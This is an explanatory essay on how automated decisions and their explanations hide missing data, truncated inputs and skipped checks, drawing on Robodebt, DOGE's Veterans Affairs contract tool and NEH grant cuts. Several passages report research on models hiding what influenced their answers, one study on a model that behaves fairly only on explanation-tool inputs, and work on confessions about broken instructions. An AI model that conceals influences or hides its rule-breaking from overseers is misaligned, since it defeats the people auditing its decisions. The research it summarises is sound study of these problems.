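A doctor who compares this list with the patient's file may lose confidence in the whole system. It could be worse if the doctor doesn't check. Ahmad and colleagues imagine a patient whose low risk score is partly explained by a low level of troponin, a protein doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. The doctor might assume that a colleague had already ruled out a heart attack, when nobody had run the test. They also worry about criminal risk scores, where a filled-in value may reflect the records of other people from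 the same background.

They recommend telling users about missing and filled-in data, but warn that people may still trust the output too much. Such a notice is probably more useful if it is specific. The loan applicant could do little with "Some values may be estimates", but would know exactly what to correct after reading "We did not have your years in your current job, so we used the average of 4".

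The bank could also report how much the blank mattered. The applicant's score is 47 plus 2 points for each year in the job, so it reaches the pass mark at 6.5 years. If 20% of applicants have been in their jobs at least that long, and the blank is unrelated to the applicant's other details or the length of the job, there is a 20% chance that the true figure would reverse the refusal. The bank can calculate this without training a new model, but only if its software recorded which values it filled in.

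### Inputs that the explanation software removes

The applicant's job history was missing before the bank made its decision. Explanation software also removes inputs on purpose, to measure how much they matter. Tools such as SHAP and LIME replace each removed input with a stand-in, which might be an average, another person's value or a black patch in an image.

The stand-ins can create inputs unlike any the model was trained on, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the resulting distortion, called missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the model's answer changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An attribution computed from such answers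 would overstate the importance of the irrelevant parts.

Researchers measure this bias by comparing the model's answers on whole inputs with its answers on masked ones:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of whole inputs to which the model gives answer c, and q(c) is the same share for masked inputs. If a model classifies 50% of whole scans and 90% of masked ones as healthy, the bias is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The bias is zero whenever masking leaves the shares unchanged, so it can miss changes to the model's answers on many individual scans if those changes cancel out.

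Some earlier remedies involved retraining or redesigning the model. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a small correction, called MCal, to its output. If z is the model's raw scores for the possible answers, the corrected scores are Wz + b. They fit W and b to pairs of whole and masked inputs, trying to make the masked input produce the same answer as the whole one. With two possible answers, W and b contain only six numbers in total.

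On the brain scans, this improved the rankings from both SHAP and LIME, meaning that the top-ranked features alone better preserved the model's original prediction. Across their medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found MCal competitive with methods that need much more computation. MCal needs only the model's outputs, so a bank could use it on a model bought from a supplier.

But MCal wouldn't reveal the loan applicant's missing job history. It uses the model's answer on the whole input as the target, and that input already includes the filled-in 4 years. The bank's linear formula also treats each input the same way however unusual the combination is, so there is no distortion for MCal to correct. The attribution describes the formula perfectly but doesn't show that the 4 years were filled in.

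Artificial inputs also make deception possible. Sridhar and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model does not use race or gender on the altered inputs that an explanation tool produces, but does when it assesses real people.

### How Robodebt filled in people's incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on filled-in values to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services ran it through Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits. Entitlements depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office normally had only an annual total from each employer.

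*Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the department dealt with this. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department compared the tax office's totals with the earnings people had declared while on benefits, and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, or accepted the total without breaking it down, the software spread the income evenly over the dates the employer had reported.

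In a simplified case, someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the second half. The employer wrongly reports that the job lasted all year. Spread over 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, the software calculates an overpayment of

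0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although the person was entitled to the full benefit. In many cases the software automatically added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to A$6,077.50.

Ms H, one of the people in Glenn's report, had almost exactly this problem. She stopped working for a business in November 2010, moved away and claimed a benefit. But the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the department sent her a debt notice for A$5,874.53. It later reduced the debt to zero.

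Averaging could also create false debts when the dates were correct, for example if a casual worker earned most of the money in a few busy weeks. It overstates income in some fortnights and understates it in others, and Glenn found that it worked in some people's favour. But people tend to claim benefits when they are earning little, which is when an average is most likely to be too high.

Few people had incomes steady enough for averaging to work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the later public inquiry and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among people on youth payments who had earnings, fewer than 3% had a stable income throughout the financial year. The figure was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight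 above or below their average.

### What the letters left out

In its first letters, the department asked people to go online and "confirm" their income, using the tax office's figure. For many people that figure was correct as an annual total. The department did not know the timing of the income, but it drew attention to the amount. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed the total because it was right, and received a debt of A$3,777.43. The department cancelled the debt after he supplied more detail about his income.

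Glenn found that the letters didn't clearly explain how using the tax figures could increase a debt, and that the online system didn't clearly state that it averaged income. Until 20 January 2017, the first letter also omitted the phone number of the team that handled these reviews. The later debt notice gave the amount owed and told people to go online for the details.

Even people who understood what had happened could struggle to prove it. Previously, if someone couldn't provide payslips, staff used their legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. They could use averaging only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual income. Under the new scheme, the department stopped asking employers, and people had to find the evidence themselves.

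Some of the reviews went back to 2010–11, although the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Mr S's employer had gone out of business. Ms H's former workplace had changed owners several times, and she couldn't get payslips from it. Ms D had her payslips and a diary of her hours, but couldn't work out how to enter them in the online system. When a staff member recalculated her debt from the payslips, it fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

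Leaving this work to the public let the department review far more cases. Staff had investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, but the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

Critics said the system had a 20% error rate, because about a fifth of the people it contacted turned out to have no debt. Glenn rejected the term "error rate" because those people had cleared up the mismatch before the department claimed anything. The department had never tried to estimate how many of the debts it did claim were too high, which was the more important figure.

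Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". That was a reasonable description of the arithmetic, since the software correctly applied its rules to the numbers it had. But it has the same weakness as the loan applicant's attribution, because a calculation can be correct for the recorded values even if some of them are wrong.

Glenn recommended that the letters explain averaging and warn that it could make a debt less accurate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the eight recommendations in the 2017 report. Clearer letters would probably have helped people like Mr S, who had misunderstood what the department needed, but they would have done much less for people who never opened the letter or could no longer get their payslips.

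### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, went much further than the Ombudsman. It found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission accepted that officials could use an average if other evidence showed that it reflected the person's actual income, for instance if the person confirmed that their pay had been regular. The department running Robodebt treated the lack of a reply as enough reason to use an average.

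Officials had early evidence that this would go wrong. In the department's own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. In a pilot the following year, about 60% of people did not respond. Glenn reports that half of those who made contact chose to proceed with the tax office's figures. The pilot figures suggest that about four in five cases relied on the tax data, without a fuller account from the person concerned.

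The gap also disappeared from officials' explanations to one another. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging, and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

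The Commission found that officials later misled the Ombudsman too. They at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the 2017 investigation, then provided it while falsely assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme had changed in response. The head of the Department of Social Services also assured the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman gave this statement substantial weight, and both departments later cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

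In one case in March 2017, a tribunal correctly decided that averaged income was not sufficient evidence of a debt. The Department of Human Services did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with important legal conclusions, which would make it easier for other people to rely on them.

In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission puts much of the blame on the reversed burden of proof. The department left people to disprove a figure it had produced itself, instead of establishing that they owed money. The Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

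The Commission recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The second proposal would matter most for a scheme like Robodebt, because an expert who read the averaging rule could have seen that it would fail for anyone with irregular work, while a person with one debt notice might have blamed a mistake in their own file.

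### The end of the scheme and compensation

In November 2019, the government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for debts. Deanna Amato had brought a test case that led it to admit the scheme was unlawful. She had worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit, but the department averaged her income over the whole year.

In 2020, the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging. By the Commission's figures, it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

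Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that, in investigations following the Royal Commission, the national anti-corruption commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Department of Social Services during work on the 2015 cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

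In June 2026, a court approved a further Robodebt settlement, the largest from a class action in Australian history. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In September, Parliament passed a law to keep the new compensation from counting as income for tax or benefits. Without it, the payments might have reduced people's benefits. The law was expected to help about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

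## Can a language model's stated reasons show how little it had read?

Unlike many scoring models, a language model doesn't need a value in every field. It can return a verdict and a paragraph of reasons after reading a whole document, part of one, or a page with nothing relevant on it.

### Why a reason always follows

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, based on everything in front of it, including its own output so far. When the prompt asks for a verdict and then a reason, the chance of getting a particular pair is

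P(verdict, reason) = P(verdict | prompt, text) × P(reason | prompt, text, verdict)

where "text" is whatever part of the document the software passed to the model. The model writes the reason after the verdict, so the reason will tend to fit the verdict whatever produced it. If the software cut the document short, the missing part doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

When a model is asked for its reasoning first, that reasoning can affect the verdict, and "reasoning models" write at length before they answer. But the verdict also depends directly on the input text, so a detail in that text can change the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

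Models also seldom decline to answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because models are trained mostly on tasks that have an answer.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of government contracts within 30 days. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (a cost-cutting unit then run by Elon Musk), wrote a tool to sort them and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

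The tool used an older OpenAI model in two passes, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. In both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an old model because the department already had a contract for it. OpenAI's models can take inputs more than 50 times as long.

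The first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although the correct values were in public databases and some were as low as $35,000. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Anyone who sorted the list by value could have noticed the repeated figure, which added up to $37.4 billion, but someone checking a single contract would have seen only one plausible number.

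The second pass flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Nearly every reason included some form of "direct patient care", the prompt's phrase for work to be spared, and a third included the claim that the department's own staff could do the work. Because the prompt supplied this wording, the model could write a specific-sounding reason without using much from the contract. For example, it flagged internet service for the department's offices as too far removed from patient care.

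One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model had marked every field "not found" but still flagged the contract. Its reason began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", then continued "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services", and concluded that the contract met the criteria. The contract itself described the lifts as critical safety devices.

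The only facts in this rationale are about what the model didn't find. The rest is an assumption, and the model could as easily have made the opposite one: finding no evidence that the work is administrative, it could have assumed that the work supports patients and concluded that the department should keep the contract. The prompt made the model more likely to flag contracts. ProPublica found that the prompt's only clarifications about past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag.

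A failure to find something can be good evidence, but its strength depends on how much the model read. Suppose 30% of a department's contracts are for work it doesn't need, and these never mention clinical use. Suppose also that 95% of the other contracts mention it somewhere. If a full reading finds no mention, the chance that the department doesn't need the contract is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.90

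But if only 40% of the needed contracts mention clinical use in their first 10,000 characters, the same finding from those pages gives

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.42

The words "without evidence" are equally true in both cases, and they don't tell a reader which one applies.

The bank in the loan example could make the same mistake. The applicant had held the job for seven years, but the bank might give a language model a file that marks years in the job as "not found". The model might then write that, without evidence of stable employment, the applicant does not meet the criteria.

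### What the engineer and the department replied

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and partly blamed a lack of time and proper tools. He said department staff later corrected the wrong values, and that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says", he told ProPublica.

The department defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". According to ProPublica, the department's press secretary said that decisions followed several levels of review by staff, including the experts responsible for each contract, and would not harm veterans' care.

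ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. That doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations, since the reviewers may have had good reasons of their own. But staff said that, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Reviewers under similar pressure would have relied heavily on the list. The ceiling-lift rationale should have prompted a careful reader to open the contract, but nothing in it showed that the model had received only the first few pages.

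### Do stated reasons mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test this by adding something to a prompt, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention the addition. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

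The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. A language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's role in 69.7% of these cases. The rate by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for the hint about an earlier conversation was 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the test. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying Young's results differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

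The difference between the reasoning and the final answer matters more for explanations, because an organisation would normally send people only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer without asking how they reached it. Either way, someone who read only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

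In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the loan example, asking seven models to make decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. For each application, another model wrote two versions that differed in one characteristic, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the applicant's writing. The researchers looked for characteristics that shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount, but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

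Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.4 percentage points more often when they wrote formally.

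These effects are small, and the rewritten applications may have differed in other ways too. After a quality check, Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the characteristics they had planned to test, but they acknowledge that some flawed pairs may remain. Still, a refused applicant could not find such an effect in a letter about debt, even though the letter would be accurate about the debt, because the pattern appears only when many pairs are compared.

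Some researchers think tests of this kind are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and warns that it can also mention a hint that had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case no single sentence would be false. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't help a person affected by the decision who needs to know about the hint.

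None of these experiments tested truncated documents. But if models often fail to mention a factor in the prompt, there is little reason to expect them to mention pages missing from it.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

If an organisation asks the model how sure it is, the answer is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. In the tests by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97% on one set of four-option questions, while the probability it assigned to its chosen option averaged 28%.

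Larger models can do much better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They measured confidence with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while one given with 25% confidence costs only 0.0625. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

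Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's confidence helped to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right 82.7% of the time, and its Brier score was better than the score of about 0.143 it would have received by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. This comparison is needed because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can score well just by getting most answers right.

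That is useful, but someone reading a decision based on part of a file also needs the model's confidence to fall when evidence is missing. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. When the researchers removed all the relevant evidence and left only boilerplate, the model's average confidence was 57%. Two versions with further training averaged 67% and 83%, close to their confidence with the evidence present. The original model gave the same answer for 90.7% of the documents without evidence when asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral.

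*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of frames a model saw from 18 to 6 and found that the share of high-confidence answers barely fell. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the error rate at a given level of confidence stayed about the same, so six frames may often have been enough.

### Letting the model answer "not enough information"

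Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, worked with Colorado's labour department on 250 questions about unemployment benefits. The researchers withheld at least one fact needed for the decision from 56% of the questions. Four AI systems with access to the relevant law and official guidance correctly declined to decide an average of only 15% of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of them, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Missing information became a reason to refuse, as it did in the ceiling-lift rationale.

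The researchers then told the models to answer "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing. They also built SPEC, which splits the work into stages. One lists what the law requires, the next checks each requirement against the facts, and a third reviews the result and determines whether any remaining gap could affect the outcome.

| System | Incomplete cases left open | Complete cases decided correctly |
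|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 8% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to defer | 44% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 30% | 85% |
| GPT 5.2, told to defer | 90% | 68% |
| SPEC, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

Whether the instruction to GPT 5.2 was an improvement depends on how many real files are incomplete. If 100 out of 1,000 were, the model given the instruction would leave 60 more incomplete cases open but correctly decide 153 fewer complete ones. Most of those 153 would probably go to a member of staff, which takes time but is better than a wrong denial.

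SPEC avoids most of this trade-off but requires more computation. However, Afane and colleagues tested it by removing facts cleanly, whereas real files contain vague statements and conflicting accounts.

Models can also be too cautious. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) describes one that declined to apply a medical score because an item was missing, without checking whether that item could change the result. In the loan example, the missing job history could decide the outcome. But an applicant whose other details already earned 62 points would pass with any job history, so the bank could approve that loan without this information.

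A model can detect that information is missing and still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on questions with missing premises. The model then detected the problem in 77.8% of such questions but declined to answer only 63.6%. When they instead trained models to check whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models declined almost every time they detected a missing premise.

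A simpler safeguard is to take the decision away from the model. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) describes a financial system in which software defers any case with a completeness score below 0.15, whatever the model would have concluded. A similar rule would have deferred the ceiling-lift contract, which had no completed fields. But it would not defer a file with nine of its ten fields completed, even if the missing field was the purpose of the contract.

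These measures work less well when the available text is misleading. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models a rule to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information. They answered 3% or less of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when a passage had been altered to support a wrong answer. Cutting part of a document can have a similar effect, for instance if a model sees the opening pages of a contract, which describe the work as facilities support, but not a later page with the detail that the work keeps patient lifts safe.

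### Telling the model about the cut

Software that shortens a document can easily add a notice that it has done so. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that marking gaps helps models find them. They removed lines from poems, number sequences and computer code, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. In a follow-up with three models, putting a placeholder at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average.

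Vaguer warnings seem to have little effect on models' confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to 500 medical questions, such as one saying that some clinical details might be incomplete. Even with the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 90.9% to 89.5%, and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. However, the researchers hadn't removed anything from the questions, so the models were arguably right to ignore the warnings and might still respond to an accurate one.

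Such a notice to the model should therefore show where the document was cut and how much is missing, for example "The document continues for another 190,000 characters". That would make clear that "not found" means "not found in the first 5%". It wouldn't show what the other 95% contained, or that another document was missing from the file. The organisation should also add the notice to the explanation, because the model may leave it out.

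### Tying reasons to quotations

If the tool had been required to quote the contract for each reason to cancel it, it would have had nothing to quote for the assumption that the ceiling lifts were administrative. Software can check that a quotation appears in the source, but it is harder to check whether the quotation supports the reason.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guidelines for better quotations, its figure rose to 85.1%. So most of its claims had support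 in the guidelines, but a reader who saw only the quotations couldn't have confirmed many of them.

A passage that supports an answer may also have played no part in producing it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) report in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that models can write an answer first and then cite whatever passage looks close enough. They found that, on questions based on Wikipedia, about one in seven citations was unfaithful in this sense. Training that rewarded correct answers didn't reduce the rate.

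Quotations are good for exposing reasons with no basis in the text. They are much less useful for detecting that the model received only part of a document, because a sentence quoted from page 2 can be genuine and relevant even if page 30, which the model never saw, reverses it.

### Training models to report their own shortfalls

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can follow its answer with a separate report, called a confession. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the report for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for reporting that it took a shortcut.

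In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If this is a share of all cases, the model failed to confess a higher share of its violations. That share would be nearly 9% if the model broke its instructions half the time. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept.

Later work has tried other designs and tested how far self-reports can be trusted. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter cannot change that answer. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that models can confess to things they were never trained to do. Llama-3.3-70B did so on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four traits, including inventing citations, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026),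 models without confession training predicted how they would behave in described situations. Their predictions barely correlated with what they did (+0.04) and understated harmful behaviour.

A confession could have caught the ceiling-lift error, because the model had access to both the empty fields and the assumption. It would be much less likely to reveal that the contract continued beyond the first 10,000 characters. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its mistake. A model that receives a shortened contract without a notice is in much the same position, but the software that shortened it can record exactly how many characters it left out.

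## How do breaches of approved limits disappear from the reasons given?

An organisation can read a whole file, calculate the score correctly and still break its own rules on how to use the result. At the invented bank, where the approved pass mark is 60, this could happen in at least five ways:

| Departure from an approved limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Use for another purpose | The bank approved the model for existing customers but uses it on new ones |
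| Changed cut-off | A manager raises the pass mark to 65 after a bad quarter, and the bank refuses an applicant who scored 62 |
| Skipped human check | The rules send incomplete files to a member of staff, but the software issues the refusal on its own |
| Required data not consulted | Staff must look at the applicant's account history before a refusal, but nobody opens it |
| Unrecorded override | The software approves a loan, and somebody changes the result to a refusal without noting who did it or why |

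One fact can belong to more than one gap. The blank job field in the loan example is a missing input, and it is also a departure from an approved limit because the bank's rules require that figure.

A breach of the approved limits gives the affected person an argument that doesn't depend on proving what the right decision would have been. The breach doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since if a member of staff had checked the file, they might have agreed with the software.

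### Why the reasons stay the same

The model has no input for whether anyone opened the file, so even an accurate feature attribution can't assign any of the score to that.

Bayes' rule gives a more general way to see the problem. For someone who reads the letter and wonders whether the bank skipped the check,

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(letter | check skipped) / P(letter | check done)

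If the bank would have sent the same letter whether or not it skipped the check, the letter is equally probable in both cases and doesn't change the odds that the check was skipped. A reader who knew that the bank skips the check in 10% of refusals would still put the chance at 10% after reading the letter.

A member of staff should have reviewed the loan file, but no one did. The bank would have given the same reasons, high card use and modest income, if someone had reviewed it and agreed with the refusal. The applicant could therefore learn of the skipped check only from a statement of how the bank handled the file, or from the bank's records.

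Overrides are even easier to hide, because attribution software can produce reasons for a refusal the model didn't recommend. Suppose an applicant passes with a score of 66, but a member of staff refuses the loan. The applicant might have lost 4 points for card use compared with someone who scored 70. The software would list card use as the main negative factor, and the bank could print it in the refusal letter.

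A changed cut-off is easier to detect. If the letter tells an applicant who scored 62 that 3 more points would have been enough, anyone who knows that the approved pass mark is 60 can see that something is wrong. This only works if the bank discloses the score and has published its pass mark, and many lenders do neither.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients received notices cancelling their grants, worth over $100 million in total. The notices carried the name of the agency's acting chairman. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. She found that two men from the Department of Government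 Efficiency (DOGE), whose engineer had written the tool for sorting Veterans Affairs contracts, had chosen which grants to cancel.

The agency normally awards grants slowly. Peer-review panels assess the applications, staff make recommendations, and a council made up of the chairperson and 26 private citizens reviews them before the chairperson decides. By law, the chairperson may not approve or reject an application without the council's recommendation, unless the grant is small or the council takes too long. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving official and former acting chairman, testified that chairs follow the council's advice more than 90% of the time.

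The agency rarely cancelled grants it had awarded. In about two decades there, Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cases, and the ones he described involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants. McMahon acknowledged that the law doesn't require the council's advice every time the agency acts against a recipient. But the law makes the chairperson responsible and ties any consequences to what that recipient has done.

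### A question with a 120-character answer

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable". On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Neither had previously worked in government or assessed a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and put some of the results on a list called "Craziest Grants".

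Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and include an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters (about 20 words). He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

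ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts and for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, giving the reason that it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone could explain many of these answers. Most humanities projects concern a culture or group of people, so on a loose reading most of them relate "at all" to diversity, which made the phrase a very low cut-off. In 20 words, ChatGPT also had little room to distinguish a project about racial equality from one with a faint connection to diversity.

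Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the grant applications or the material NEH staff produced while reviewing them. He thought the spreadsheet gave "a thorough description" of each grant. He and Fox decided that a summary was enough, although the agency had the full applications on file, whereas in the Veterans Affairs case software truncated the contract documents before the model processed them.

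### What the acting chairman saw

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in one spreadsheet, with a yes or no for each grant and a column headed "DEI Rationale". He sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written rationales. McDonald later testified that he did not consider AI appropriate for choosing grants to cancel.

McDonald did not know where the rationales came from, but he noticed that some were weak. In an email to Fox on 1 April, he wrote that where a rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". But he added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

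A careful reader could catch the rationales that made no sense more easily than the plausible ones. McDonald would have had reason to doubt the plausible ones too if the spreadsheet had included the question Fox asked ChatGPT and a note that nobody at DOGE had read the applications.

### What the notices gave as reasons

DOGE staff drafted the notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. In one version, they told recipients that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting money to further the President's agenda. They cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy but did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or DOGE.

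They also wrote that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken their grant's terms. A recipient who took this reason seriously might have spent weeks gathering proof of compliance, which would have been useless because the decision was based on the project's subject.

In the notice, the agency did admit one departure from normal procedure, saying that "exceptional circumstances" prevented it from following the traditional notification process. This may have made matters worse, since readers could easily assume that an agency willing to admit a shortcut in sending the notice had taken no larger ones in making the decision.

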